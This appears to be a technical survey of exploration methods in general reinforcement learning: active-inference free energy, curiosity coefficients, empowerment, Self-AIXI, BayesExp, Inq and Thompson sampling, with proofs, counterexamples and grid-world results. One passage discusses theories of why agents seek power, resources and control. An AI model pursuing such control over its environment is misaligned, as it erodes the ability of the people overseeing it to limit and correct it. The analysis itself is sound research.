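The paper then assumes a "precise" agent, whose own dynamics contain no random fluctuations. Da Costa and colleagues justify this assumption for people and other large organisms because such organisms obey classical mechanics. The assumption lets the paper replace ln P(a | x) with ln P(o | x), which turns the right-hand side into an expected free energy. The information term depends on this substitution.

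The result describes how an agent behaves but doesn't prescribe its goals. G(a) is −ln P(a), so it is low for whatever the agent usually does. If an agent takes one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, their values of G are 0.105 and 2.303, regardless of which action is more informative. The "preferences" in this derivation are the agent's own predictions, averaged over the actions it is likely to take. If a designer substitutes some other goal, the identity that justified the formula no longer holds. In Da Costa and colleagues' version, the split into value and information gain is also only a lower bound on G.

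The defenders have changed their account of G. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) presented it as an upper bound on the surprise of the agent's future state, assuming convergence to a steady state. The 2022 paper says it is not a bound.

In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) looked for a single definition of the expected free energy, G, from which its four common forms would follow. One candidate yields all four, but they found no published justification for it, and it restricts which observations an agent can prefer when it cannot see the state directly. The other has a justification but yields only two forms, neither of which is the split into information and preference. In a revised version, they note that the literature unifies the forms for systems without random fluctuations.

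Even some of the critics describe the information term as natural. In *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues), all three critics join Anil Seth in answering the "Dark Room" objection, which asks why an agent that avoids surprise doesn't shut itself in a dark room. They reply that information-seeking terms arise from the mathematics over extended sequences, "instead of being bolted on ad hoc". They add that several free-energy formulas are possible and that experiments could distinguish between them.

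*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) keeps the ordinary variational free energy and instead changes the model by adding "epistemic priors". One of these weights an observation in proportion to exp(KL), where KL is how much the agent would learn from it about the model's unknown parameters. Minimising free energy then minimises expected free energy plus a cost for changing beliefs. This makes the mathematics consistent, but the curiosity now comes from a prior that the designer chose. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to more kinds of unknown parameters.

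Nuijten and colleagues tested the priors in two small mazes, running 200 episodes in each. In the T-maze, one arm holds a reward and a cue shows which one. In the Reactivity Maze, moves can fail at random, and the agent can take a safe reward of 0.33 or try for a reward of 1.

| Planner | Cue visits, T-maze | Success, T-maze | Cue visits, Reactivity Maze | Mean reward, Reactivity Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
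| Free energy with epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Free energy without them | 0% | 48% | 0% | 0.33 |
| Same, corrected for optimism about chance | 0% | 52% | 0% | 0.18 |
| Expected free energy of fixed plans | 100% | 100% | 66% | 0.56 |
| Sophisticated Inference, a tree search | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

The planners without epistemic priors fail because they assign no value to the cue's information. A Bayes-optimal agent would visit the cue in the T-maze for the task reward alone, since guessing earns 0 on average and knowing earns 1. The priors therefore substitute for this missing value, as the bonuses do for agents that plan with frozen beliefs. In a third test, a grid world with a key and a locked door, the corrected planner succeeded in 89% of episodes both with and without the priors.

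Friston and colleagues argue that no value function of states can produce information-seeking, because the value of information depends on beliefs. This is true of physical states, but not of the states in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, which include the agent's belief.

### Sufficient curiosity

If λ is still a choice, the theory should say how large it has to be. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, give a condition for agents that repeatedly choose an experiment a and observe its outcome. At each step, the agent chooses the a that maximises

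λ · IG(a) − C(a)

where IG(a) is the expected information gain about some unknown quantity and C(a) is the expected penalty, an estimate of how far the outcome will fall short of the ideal. Penalties are never negative. Curiosity is "sufficient" if

λ ≥ min over a of C(a) / IG(a)

At least one experiment then has a score of zero or more, so the one the agent chooses does too. Its information, multiplied by λ, is therefore at least as large as its expected penalty.

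The first theorem concerns learning. It assumes that the unknown quantity has discrete possible values and that the prior over them has a finite entropy H₀. It also assumes that, for the chosen experiment, the wrong hypotheses on average predict a penalty at least A higher than the true one does. The expected weight on wrong hypotheses is then at most ε after

T ≥ λ_max · H₀ / (A · ε)

steps, where λ_max is the largest λ used so far. With H₀ = 3, λ = 2, A = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that is 120 steps.

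In the proof, A times the weight on wrong hypotheses is at most the expected penalty at every step, and the expected penalty is at most λ times the information gain. The expected gains add up to at most H₀. This limits the average weight on wrong hypotheses over the T steps, so the weight must be at most ε at some step up to T. The proof does not establish the theorem's stronger claim that the weight is at most ε at step T itself.

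The second theorem limits regret when the unknown function has a Gaussian process prior. With high probability, the total regret after T steps is at most

λ_max · ρ_T + L · (√ζ_T + √(2/π)) · √(K · T · ρ_T) + B₁ + … + B_T

Here ρ_T is the most information that T experiments could provide, L measures how sharply regret changes with the outcome, and B_t is the largest error in the agent's penalty estimate at step t. K depends on the noise, and ζ_T depends on T and the required confidence. If the error in the penalty estimate stays constant, the bound grows in proportion to T.

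Information gain shrinks as the agent learns, so λ must rise to satisfy the condition unless the expected penalty shrinks at least as fast. For example, if the penalty stays at 0.05 while the gain from the best experiment falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the required λ rises from 0.5 to 50.

This weakens both theorems. Suppose every experiment has an expected penalty of at least c. To satisfy the condition for T steps, λ_max times the total information must be at least c · T, so λ_max must be at least c · T / H₀, as with the limit on a fixed coefficient. The first theorem's bound on the average weight of wrong hypotheses then never falls below c/A. In the second theorem, the first term of the bound is at least c · T, so the theorem cannot show that average regret approaches zero.

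Noise alone can keep the penalty above zero. Li and colleagues tested the regret bound on a function with 200 possible inputs, measured with a noise of 0.05. Their unbiased estimate of the penalty was the distance between the measured outcome and the best possible value, so its expected value was always at least 0.05 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.04. They kept λ fixed at 0.3, 1, 3 or 6 in each run, but any fixed λ would violate the condition on most steps of a long enough run. They report that the smaller values of λ gave the lowest regret once curiosity was sufficient.

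Their other experiments also varied λ:

- In a test with six hypotheses and four actions, only one action was clearly informative. They tried λ = 0.05, 0.8 and 2, and found that the agent needed enough curiosity to learn the truth.
- In a simulated chemical plume, the agent had to find the source among 400 locations, estimate the wind, or identify which of six sources were active, without saturating its sensors. Tasks with less informative measurements needed a larger λ, but too large a value worsened the estimates.
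- In a simulated power grid with 40 inputs and four outcomes, they tried λ = 0.1, 1 and 10. Regret levelled off only if λ was large enough, and values above that level increased the early losses.

Each result is an average over five runs, and the error bars show only a fifth of a standard deviation, so the curves look more distinct than the data justify.

The paper's practical advice is inconsistent. After the first theorem, it recommends raising λ when information gain is small, but after the second, it recommends starting with a large λ and reducing it. The first recommendation follows from the condition, but the second follows only if penalties fall faster than information gain.

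The rule also evaluates actions only one step ahead, in a setting where an experiment does not change what the agent can do next. If an agent must fetch a key before it can open a box and learn what is inside, the rule gives no credit for fetching the key, because that step reveals nothing. The theorems do not cover traps, delayed payoffs or long-run planning in general environments.

### Empowerment

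Empowerment rewards an agent for having influence, whether or not it has anything left to learn. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in 2005. For a sequence z of k actions after history h, it is

Emp(h) = max over p(z) of I(z ; later observations | h)

where I is mutual information and p(z) is a distribution over action sequences. It measures how much someone could learn about the agent's actions from their results, if the agent varied its actions in the most revealing way. An agent facing four doors that lead to four recognisably different rooms has an empowerment of 2 bits for one step. In a locked cell where every action has the same result, it has none. Random pictures on a screen add nothing if the agent cannot affect them.

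Empowerment and information gain can therefore favour different situations. Once the agent has learned where each of the four doors leads, opening them provides no information gain, but the doors still give it 2 bits of empowerment. The agent can also learn a great deal from an unfamiliar broadcast without gaining any influence.

Empowerment is hard to compute exactly, so practical methods train a model q to predict actions from their results. The model's performance gives a lower bound on empowerment, which becomes exact when q matches the true probabilities of the actions given their results.

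### Self-AIXI and the empowerment argument

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that ideal agents already seek empowerment. It starts from Self-AIXI (Catt et al., 2023). AIXI plans by searching through all its future actions. Self-AIXI instead predicts its own behaviour with a mixture of candidate policies, ζ, which it updates by Bayes' rule as it observes its actions. It then takes the action with the highest value under ξ, assuming that it will follow ζ afterwards.

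Hayashi and Takahashi write the choice as maximising

Q(h, a) − λ · ln (π∗(a | h) / ζ(a | h))

where Q is the estimated value of the action and π∗ is the optimal policy. On average under π∗, the logarithm is KL(π∗ ‖ ζ), the distance between the optimal policy and the agent's prediction of itself. They then split the practical lower bound on empowerment into true mutual information minus the error of the guessing model q. If q is ζ and the true distribution is π∗, that error is the same KL divergence. As Self-AIXI learns and ζ approaches π∗, the divergence falls to zero and the bound rises. They conclude that universal agents maximise empowerment.

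The argument has several gaps. The abstract describes the penalty as an established term of Self-AIXI, but according to the paper, the original agent has λ = 0 and so no explicit penalty of this kind. Computing the penalty also requires the agent to know π∗, the policy it is trying to find. With a positive λ, the penalty steers the agent away from π∗. If π∗ gives an action a probability of 0.9 and ζ gives it 0.5, the action loses 0.59λ, while an alternative with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 gains 1.61λ. An appendix introduces λ as positive and later treats it as negative, without explanation.

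The identification conflates two probabilities. Empowerment depends on how well the agent's actions can be inferred from their results, and so on the probability of an action given its result, whereas a policy gives the probability of an action before its result is known. If the two are equal for a single step, the result gives no information about the action, and the mutual information is zero.

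Even if one accepts the identification, bringing ζ closer to π∗ makes the estimate of empowerment more accurate but doesn't move the agent to where it has more influence. An agent in the locked cell can predict its own optimal behaviour perfectly and still have zero empowerment, and the penalty gives it no reason to leave.

The convergence result does not help with exploration either. It shows that Self-AIXI's value approaches the best value in the mixture ξ, so the agent becomes at most as good as AIXI. Orseau's theorem contradicts Hayashi and Takahashi's claim that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment to which it gives positive prior weight.

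Hayashi and Takahashi also use the identification to explain power-seeking, the tendency to acquire resources and control. Turner and colleagues, among others, have explained it as a means to future reward. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that it can also come directly from the drive for empowerment. In their example, an agent chooses between two regions with the same short-term reward, one with many possible actions and one with few. They say that a purely reward-seeking agent might be indifferent between the regions, while an empowerment-seeking agent prefers the one that gives it more control.

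An agent rewarded for empowerment would choose the region with more control if it offered more distinguishable outcomes. But the paper doesn't prove that AIXI or Self-AIXI receives such a reward, and it reports no experiments. A far-sighted reward-seeker would also prefer that region if the extra options could earn more reward later. The example therefore doesn't show that power-seeking in universal agents has a source other than expected reward.

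## Exploring by a separate rule: BayesExp and Inq

With a fixed coefficient λ, a bonus for learning eventually becomes too small to justify further exploration. A designer can avoid this by keeping the bonus separate from the reward. The agent then has two value functions over the same beliefs, one for expected task reward and one for expected information gain. It uses the second only to decide when and how to explore, so nobody has to choose how to weigh information against reward. It is difficult to find a rule that keeps the agent exploring forever and still lets it earn nearly the best reward.

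### Why occasional random moves are not enough

A common rule is to take a random action on a fixed share of steps, such as 1%. The agent never stops taking these random actions, so its value can stay below the best possible value by a roughly constant amount. It could instead explore at step t with probability 1/t. This probability approaches zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent still explores infinitely often.

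Leike gives an example in which even that fails, because a single exploratory step reveals nothing. One action always gives a reward of ε/2. The other leads down a corridor that takes a whole effective horizon to cross. In one environment the corridor leads nowhere, and in each of the others a reward of 1 becomes available at its far end from some step k onwards. To check for the reward, the agent has to take the exploratory action many times in a row. Since the reward could appear at any time, the agent must also repeat the search forever. If it stops searching and the reward then appears, it falls short by ε/2 from then on.

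An agent that explores with probability 1/t almost never makes such a search. The expected number of times that it explores on two consecutive steps is

1/(1 × 2) + 1/(2 × 3) + 1/(3 × 4) + … = 1

over its whole life, and longer runs are rarer still.

Lattimore and Hutter solved this with an agent that, at step t, starts a burst of log t random actions with probability 1/t. The rest of the time, it follows the best policy for the first environment on its list that fits its history. Under geometric discounting, the effective horizon is constant, so the bursts eventually become long enough to cover it. They take up only about 95 of the first million steps. Lattimore and Hutter proved that with probability 1 this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

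Random actions search very slowly, though. If the agent has two actions to choose from and needs a particular sequence of 11 actions, a random burst of that length succeeds with probability 1/2,048. The agent starts only about ln t bursts by step t, so it would need about e^2048 steps, a number with almost 900 digits, to expect one success. BayesExp and Inq replace the random actions with the most informative plan the agent can find.

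### BayesExp

BayesExp comes from Lattimore's *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, a doctoral thesis. In Leike's version, the designer chooses thresholds εₜ that fall towards zero. Whenever the agent is not already exploring, it does the following:

1. It finds the effective horizon H for the current threshold εₜ.
2. It computes the highest expected information gain that any policy could achieve over the next H steps.
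3. If this gain is greater than εₜ, it follows the most informative policy for all H steps.
4. Otherwise, it takes one step of the Bayes-optimal policy for task reward and starts again.

The effect appears in the delayed-payoff example, where a risky action may start to give a payoff at some unknown step. Suppose that γ = 0.9, εₜ = 1/√t and a trial at step 100 has failed. Another trial at step 101 would yield only 0.0014 bits, and the threshold is about 0.1, so the agent returns to the safe action. As it waits, the threshold falls and the information available from a trial rises, because there are more past steps at which the payoff could have started. At roughly step 300, the information reaches the threshold and the agent tries again. If the risky action keeps failing, later trials come at roughly steps 1,500, 18,000 and 1.4 million. With a bonus and λ = 6, the agent would have made one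 more trial and then stopped for good, whereas BayesExp never stops trying and so eventually finds any payoff that exists.

BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the effective horizon never shrinks as the agent ages and H/εₜ grows more slowly than t. One can see where the second condition comes from by counting exploration phases. The agent expects more than εₜ bits from every phase that it starts by step t, and its total expected gain is at most the entropy of its prior, Ent(w). It therefore expects at most Ent(w)/εₜ phases of at most H steps each, and its expected exploration time is at most

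Ent(w) · H / εₜ

In the true environment, the average can be larger by a factor of at most 1/w(μ). If H/εₜ grows more slowly than t, exploration takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time. The rest of the time, the agent would learn little from any plan within the horizon, so its predictions about all such plans are nearly right, and the policy it predicts to be best is nearly optimal.

These bounds become useful only very late. For eight equally likely environments, with the same discounting and thresholds, the bound on exploration by step 1 million is 1.6 million steps, which is more than the agent has taken. By step 10 billion, the bound is 2.6% of the agent's steps.

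### Counting mistakes on a finite list

Weak optimality puts no limit on the number of bad steps. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, found such a limit for a version of BayesExp with a list of K environments. This version uses a fixed threshold and measures disagreement by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two environments give to the same event.

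The agent considers the best policy for each remaining environment and the Bayes-optimal policy. For each policy, it calculates how far each remaining environment's predictions for the next d steps differ from the mixture's. If the largest difference exceeds ε/4, the agent follows the policy that produces it for d steps and adds the square of each environment's difference to that environment's running total. It removes an environment when its total exceeds log(4K/δ²). Otherwise, if no difference exceeds ε/4, the agent takes one Bayes-optimal step.

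With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent falls short by more than ε on at most

416 · (K · d / ε²) · log(4K/δ²)

steps, where d = log(ε/12)/log γ. The true environment probably stays on the list because the mixture soon learns to predict it, which keeps its total low. Every exploration phase adds at least ε²/16 to the total of some environment, so the number of phases is limited. Exploration itself accounts for only 16 of the 416. The other 400 cover steps on which the agent is following the Bayes-optimal policy but has a considerable chance of soon starting to explore, which already lowers its value.

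For eight environments, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 145 million steps. No algorithm could do much better on every list. Lattimore and Hutter describe lists on which any agent must make a number of errors of order

K / (ε² · (1 − γ)) · log(K/δ)

with probability above δ. This matches their upper bound except for a factor of log(1/ε). In these lists, one lever pays 1/2 for certain and the other pays 1 with a probability slightly above or below 1/2. The environments differ in when the better lever changes, so the agent has to test the uncertain lever again in each of K periods.

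The limit on errors is much lower when the environments on the list are easier to tell apart. Suppose there are eight levers, only immediate reward counts, and in each environment a different lever gives a reward with probability 0.5 while the others do so with probability 0.2. A separate theorem then limits the errors to about 2,500, compared with 3.1 million from the general formula. The agent benefits automatically because it removes environments faster when their predictions are clearly different.

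### Why strong optimality requires chance

BayesExp is at most weakly optimal because its choices are deterministic. Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal relies on long runs of "down" moves, which give no reward at first. Each run lowers the agent's value, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making them. It then misses any reward that a later run would lead to.

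A run needs to cover only a quarter of the remaining discount weight, which takes 29 steps for γ = 0.99. An agent that has stopped making such runs can fall short by at least 1/4 forever. The proof works for any computable discount weights.

An agent that acts partly at random can avoid the dilemma. Its value is an average over its future random choices, so a search it will probably not complete hardly lowers that value. Over an endless life, the agent can still complete infinitely many searches, in which case there is no step after which a hidden reward is sure to stay hidden.

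Randomising only the decision to start exploring is not enough. Suppose an agent occasionally commits to a ten-step search that gives no reward, while a safe action would give a reward of 1/2 at each step. With γ = 0.9, the agent's value after the first step is 0.31 below the best, because it is certain to continue the search. Making these searches rarer does not reduce this gap.

### Inq's expeditions

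*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* introduced Inq, short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner", which decides at every step whether to keep exploring. An m-step expedition is a plan for the next m steps that specifies an action for every sequence of percepts that might occur. For each length m, Inq finds the expedition with the highest expected information gain, V_IG.

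At every step, Inq considers expeditions of all lengths that could start now. It also considers those that it could have started up to m − 1 steps ago, and works out what each would do next after the percepts since then. It takes the next action of each expedition with probability

ρ = min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · V_IG }

where η is a constant chosen by the designer, and V_IG is the expected gain at the expedition's starting point. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action for task reward. It is therefore more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

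The first term in the formula caps each probability so that the total cannot exceed 1. An expedition of length m has m possible starting points, so expeditions of that length have a combined probability of at most 1/(m(m + 1)). These limits add up to 1 over all lengths.

To complete an expedition of m steps, Inq has to choose it m times in a row, which has probability ρᵐ. The table gives the highest possible values:

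| Length m | Chance of following one expedition at a step | Combined chance for this length | Chance of completing an expedition by repeated choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/144 |
| 3 | 1/36 | 1/12 | 1/46,656 |
| 10 | 1/1,100 | 1/110 | about 4 × 10⁻³¹ |

The agent may also complete an expedition because other plans happen to recommend the same actions, but the proof relies only on the chance in the last column. That chance is tiny for long expeditions but positive as long as there is something to learn. Inq continues to consider expeditions that began in the past because, if it considered only new ones, it might have no chance of completing a long one.

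### Why Inq's value approaches the best

The proof assumes that the true environment is on the list, that the prior has finite entropy and that the effective horizon is bounded. It divides time into blocks of m steps, for a fixed m. At the start of a block, Inq has at least a ρᵐ chance of completing the best expedition. The expected gain from that expedition is at least ρ/η, because ρ is at most η · V_IG. The expected gain from the whole block is therefore at least ρᵐ⁺¹/η.

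All these gains come from a finite supply, the entropy of the prior. There are m ways to place the blocks, and averages in the true environment μ can exceed those in the mixture by a factor of at most 1/w(μ). Summing over all steps gives

E[ρ₁ᵐ⁺¹ + ρ₂ᵐ⁺¹ + ρ₃ᵐ⁺¹ + …] ≤ m · η · Ent(w) / w(μ)

Since the right-hand side is finite, ρ approaches zero with probability 1.

The total probability of exploring must then also approach zero. Expeditions of M or more steps have a combined probability of at most 1/M, whatever the agent believes. There are only finitely many kinds of shorter expedition, and the probability of each approaches zero.

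The cap on ρ for a given plan length is fixed, so ρ can approach zero only if V_IG does. The agent eventually learns almost nothing from even the most informative m-step plan. By the same argument as for KL-KSA, its predictions then become accurate for every m-step plan, including those it never carries out.

The last step is to choose m large enough that the next m steps carry all but a small fraction ε of the discount weight. Inq's estimate of the value of any policy is then almost correct, and the policy it considers best is almost the best. Inq also becomes less and less likely to depart from that policy within m steps. The gap between Inq's value and the optimal value therefore approaches zero with probability 1, which is strong asymptotic optimality.

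### More farsighted agents

A bounded horizon means that, for every ε, the agent never has to look more than some fixed number of steps ahead. Geometric discounting gives a bounded horizon. If the horizon grows, the last part of the proof fails, because the agent's predictions become accurate over any fixed number of steps, but the number it needs keeps increasing. Suppose the error in predicting k steps ahead at step t is k/(k + t). For k = 10, the error is about 0.01 at step 1,000 and continues to shrink. But if the agent has to look t steps ahead at step t, the error is always 1/2.

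Cohen, Catt and Hutter tentatively suspected that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but they left the question open. Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic agent is even weakly optimal with discount weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), which put half of the remaining weight beyond the next t steps. In their example, "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 1/4, but a reward of 1 may be available after an unbroken run of "down" moves from some step t to step 2t. Each search of this length reduces the agent's average value so far by at least 1/64, but an agent that stops searching can fall short of the optimal value by at least 1/8 forever.

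BayesExp avoids this only if its horizon grows more slowly than time. The designer can then always find thresholds that fall slowly enough to satisfy the condition on H/εₜ.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, another well-known method, explores without measuring information. It draws one environment at random from the agent's posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again. It was first used for bandit problems, in 1933. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proved that the agent's expected shortfall approaches zero for any countable list of environments that contains the true one.

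Informally, if the agent draws an environment that is too optimistic, it earns less than that environment predicts and learns that the environment was wrong. If it draws one that is too pessimistic, it may learn nothing. But it always has some chance of drawing the true environment or one like it, and the high rewards it then earns are evidence against the pessimistic ones.

In the delayed-payoff example, suppose the agent draws a new environment every 22 steps, the effective horizon for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. After a failure at step 100, it assigns probability 1/103 to a later payoff. On average, it tries the risky action again after somewhat more than 100 draws. If that attempt fails, the probability falls and the next wait is longer, but the agent never rules out a later payoff, so it keeps trying without needing a bonus or a threshold.

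Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent commits to each draw. If the first risky action of a period gives no reward, the agent still takes that action for the other 21 steps, and its value at that moment is about 0.45 below the optimal value. If the reward never comes, this happens infinitely often. In Leike and colleagues' counterexample, the agent commits to only two steps, but with γ = 0.9 it still loses 0.045 of value each time.

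Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, which allows serious mistakes forever as long as their probability approaches zero. Their theorem has the advantage of placing no limit on how fast the horizon grows. Weak optimality instead limits the share of time spent on mistakes, and neither guarantee implies the other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but Leike and colleagues had left that question open.

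Thompson sampling explores only policies that are best in some environment on the list, so it may never learn about other policies. BayesExp investigates anything that is informative enough. Thompson sampling's exploration is therefore more directed towards reward, but it can still explore far more than is worthwhile. Leike and colleagues give the example of a familiar lever that gives a reward of 0.999 and 100 others, one of which gives 1 and the rest nothing. Over 100 steps, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the familiar lever and gets 0.1 less reward than if it had always pulled the best one. Thompson sampling tries about 50 of the others before it finds the best one, so it gets about 50 less.

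### Tests in grid worlds

Cohen, Catt and Hutter compared Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in the *AIXIjs* grid world. They used the same kind of dispenser, discounting, planning settings and number of runs as the *AIXIjs* tests of knowledge-seeking agents, so the agents looked only six steps ahead. They used a grid of 20 by 20 tiles as well as the 10 by 10 one. They gave Inq a uniform prior and set η = 1 after finding that values up to 1 worked well.

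All three agents performed about equally well in the small grid. In the large one, Inq and BayesExp performed similarly, and both collected more reward than Thompson sampling. Cohen, Catt and Hutter published the results as curves, without a table of scores. They attribute the difference to the short planning horizon. When the Thompson agent draws an environment whose dispenser is more than six steps away, it sees no reward within reach and acts at random. From the middle of the small grid, an agent can reach about 75 of the 100 tiles in six steps, but in the large grid it can reach at most 85 of 400. Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to visit new tiles, whether or not they expect a reward there.

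The experiment suggests that information gain is a useful guide for exploration when an agent plans only a few steps ahead, but it doesn't test the mechanism in the proof. When Inq plans six steps ahead, it has at most a 1 in 256 trillion chance of completing a six-step expedition by choosing it repeatedly. Its exploration must have come mainly from shorter expeditions and from plans that happened to agree. These are often enough to explore a grid, because almost every informative plan leads towards unvisited tiles. A long corridor that provides no new information until the end would be a harder test.

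### Speed and lost reward

None of the guarantees for infinite lists includes a rate. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) showed that some classes of environments allow no finite limit on the number of bad steps. These classes are not compact, which roughly means that no finite selection of environments can represent the rest to a given accuracy.

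The limits in Inq's proof are very loose, even for short lists of environments. With eight equally likely environments and η = 1, the expected number of steps on which Inq follows a one-step expedition with probability 0.1 or more is at most 2,400. For three-step expeditions and a probability of 0.02, the limit is 450 million. Inq may learn much faster in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

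Another limit is that no computable deterministic agent is even weakly optimal in all computable environments. Given any deterministic program for choosing actions, Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent does something other than what the program would do, and 0 otherwise. An agent that runs the program gets no reward there, and the environment is computable because the program is. According to Cohen, Catt and Hutter, a similar argument shows that computable agents that act at random cannot be strongly optimal. Inq would be computable with a finite list of environments.

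The guarantees also don't cover what the agent loses while it learns, including any permanent harm. Leike's result on total lost reward partly covers these losses, but it requires that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike and colleagues define this to mean that the effect of earlier mistakes on the best attainable value approaches zero over time.

Geometric discounting makes that requirement very hard to meet. Suppose an earlier mistake has left the agent five steps from the only source of reward. With γ = 0.9, the agent loses 41% of the best value on the way there, however old it is. If the horizon grows, the same five steps matter less and less. Leike and colleagues suggest discount weights of e^(−√t)/√t, for which the horizon grows roughly in proportion to √t. They prove that, with these weights, Thompson sampling's average loss per step approaches zero in any finite environment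 where the agent can always return to where it was. Inq's proof requires a bounded horizon, so it doesn't apply to these weights.

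## When the highest intrinsic reward is not the most informative experience

BayesExp and Inq explore by seeking information gain. Other agents collect bonuses for rare observations, surprise or empowerment, and their designers hope that pursuing these bonuses will also teach them about the world. Viteri and colleagues asked what an agent could know after earning as much intrinsic reward as possible. They assumed that the agent maximises its reward perfectly, so if it still misses evidence it could have had, the cause is the reward rather than the learning algorithm.

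### Blackwell's comparison

To say that an agent missed something, one needs a way to compare bodies of evidence. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied a strict comparison, in which one experiment is more informative than another if seeing its result lets a person do at least as well in any decision as seeing the other's. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that this is equivalent to being able to produce the other experiment's result by adding randomness to the result of the first. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended the theory to experiments with infinitely many possible outcomes.

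The uncertain lever from the earlier example pays with probability 0.8 in a rich environment and 0.2 in a poor one. Suppose one agent sees the result directly, and another sees it through a faulty sensor that gives the wrong reading a quarter of the time. The sensor then reads "paid" with probability 0.65 in the rich environment and 0.35 in the poor one. The first agent can imitate the faulty sensor by reversing its own result with probability 1/4, without knowing which environment it is in.

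The second agent cannot imitate the direct view exactly. Its two probabilities differ by 0.3, and processing the reading cannot widen that gap. The direct view's probabilities differ by 0.6, so any imitation must be off by at least 0.15 in one of the environments. Passing on the reading unchanged achieves this minimum.

Statisticians call this smallest achievable error the deficiency. For an available experiment E and a target experiment T, it is

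δ(E, T) = lowest over G of the highest over ν of TV(G(E) in ν, T in ν)

where G is a randomised procedure for turning results of E into imitations of T, and TV is the total variation distance. The same G has to work in every environment ν. The deficiency also limits how much an agent can lose in a decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. If the two environments are equally likely and the agent earns 1 for naming the right one, it expects 0.8 with the direct view and 0.65 with the faulty sensor, a loss of exactly 0.15.

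### Comparing policies

Following a policy is also an experiment, and its result is the history. In Viteri and colleagues' criterion, policy π explores at least as well as policy ρ if histories from π can be used to imitate histories from ρ, with the error over ρ's first n steps approaching zero as π's history grows, for every n. If ρ does not also explore at least as well as π, then π strictly dominates ρ. A policy that explores at least as well as every other is called "sufficient".

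The agent has no time limit, and the procedure G may differ for each ρ, n and level of accuracy. But both policies start from the first step in the same environment. The criterion is therefore stricter than the guarantee for KL-KSA, which concerns only what the agent could still do from the history it has reached. Under Viteri and colleagues' criterion, an agent that gave up its only chance to learn something has explored badly, even if its predictions are accurate from then on.

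### The alarm machine

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The candidate environments differ only in when the alarm rings, if it does. The agent's first action permanently puts the machine into one of two modes:

- Inspection tells the agent whether the alarm will ever ring. The display then stays off.
- Play leaves the display on but doesn't answer the question. The agent can choose which of two groups of symbols the display shows, and the machine adds a random colour.

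After the first step, display steps alternate with alarm steps. At each alarm step, in either mode, the agent observes whether the alarm is ringing. The agent knows how the display works, and it works the same way in every environment.

Inspection is sufficient because an agent that inspects can imitate any other policy. It sees the same alarm steps and can simulate the display's output by flipping coins.

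Now suppose a policy inspects with probability s, and someone uses its history to imitate the result of an inspection. Choose any length of history t, and compare the environment in which the alarm never rings with one in which it rings after step t. If the agent did not inspect, its history is equally likely in both. If it did, the answers differ. The total variation distance between the two distributions of histories is therefore s. For the inspection result itself, the distance is 1. If an imitation has an error of at most ε in each environment, it can fall short of that distance by at most 2ε, so

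1 ≤ s + 2ε, and therefore ε ≥ (1 − s)/2

A simple procedure reaches this limit by copying the answer if the agent inspected and flipping a coin if it didn't. A policy that inspects 60% of the time therefore has an error of 0.2, and one that never inspects has an error of 0.5. Waiting longer does not reduce the error, because for every t there is an environment in which the alarm rings after t.

### Why the display earns more

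Some of the rewards depend on the agent's beliefs, so Viteri and colleagues specify a prior. It gives a probability of 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to the first alarm step, 1/8 to the second, and so on. The table shows the surprise rewards that an agent expects in each mode:

| Step | Shannon, inspection | Shannon, play | Square, inspection | Square, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 | 2 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
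| Every display step | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| First alarm step | 0.5 | 0.81 | −0.75 | −0.625 |

At startup, both modes give one of four equally likely observations, so the surprise is the same even though only inspection reveals whether the alarm will ring. After that, the random colour adds 1 bit of Shannon surprise at every display step in play mode. The playing agent also expects more surprise from the alarm, because it hasn't learned whether the alarm will ring. An agent that maximises either reward therefore never inspects, for any discount factor between 0 and 1.

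The count bonus comes from *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), by Marc Bellemare and others, which replaced exact visit counts with "pseudo-counts" derived from how much a prediction model changes after an observation. In the alarm example, the bonus for an observation seen N times before is 1/√(N + 1). An inspecting agent sees almost only zeros, so it collects less than a playing agent, which sees several kinds of observation. Over 64 steps, the inspecting agent can earn at most 16.6, while an agent that keeps pressing one of the play buttons earns at least 19.5. For every finite horizon of 64 steps or more, the best policy never inspects. Over an infinite horizon, every policy has an infinite total bonus and an average bonus per step of zero, so neither quantity can be used to rank the policies.

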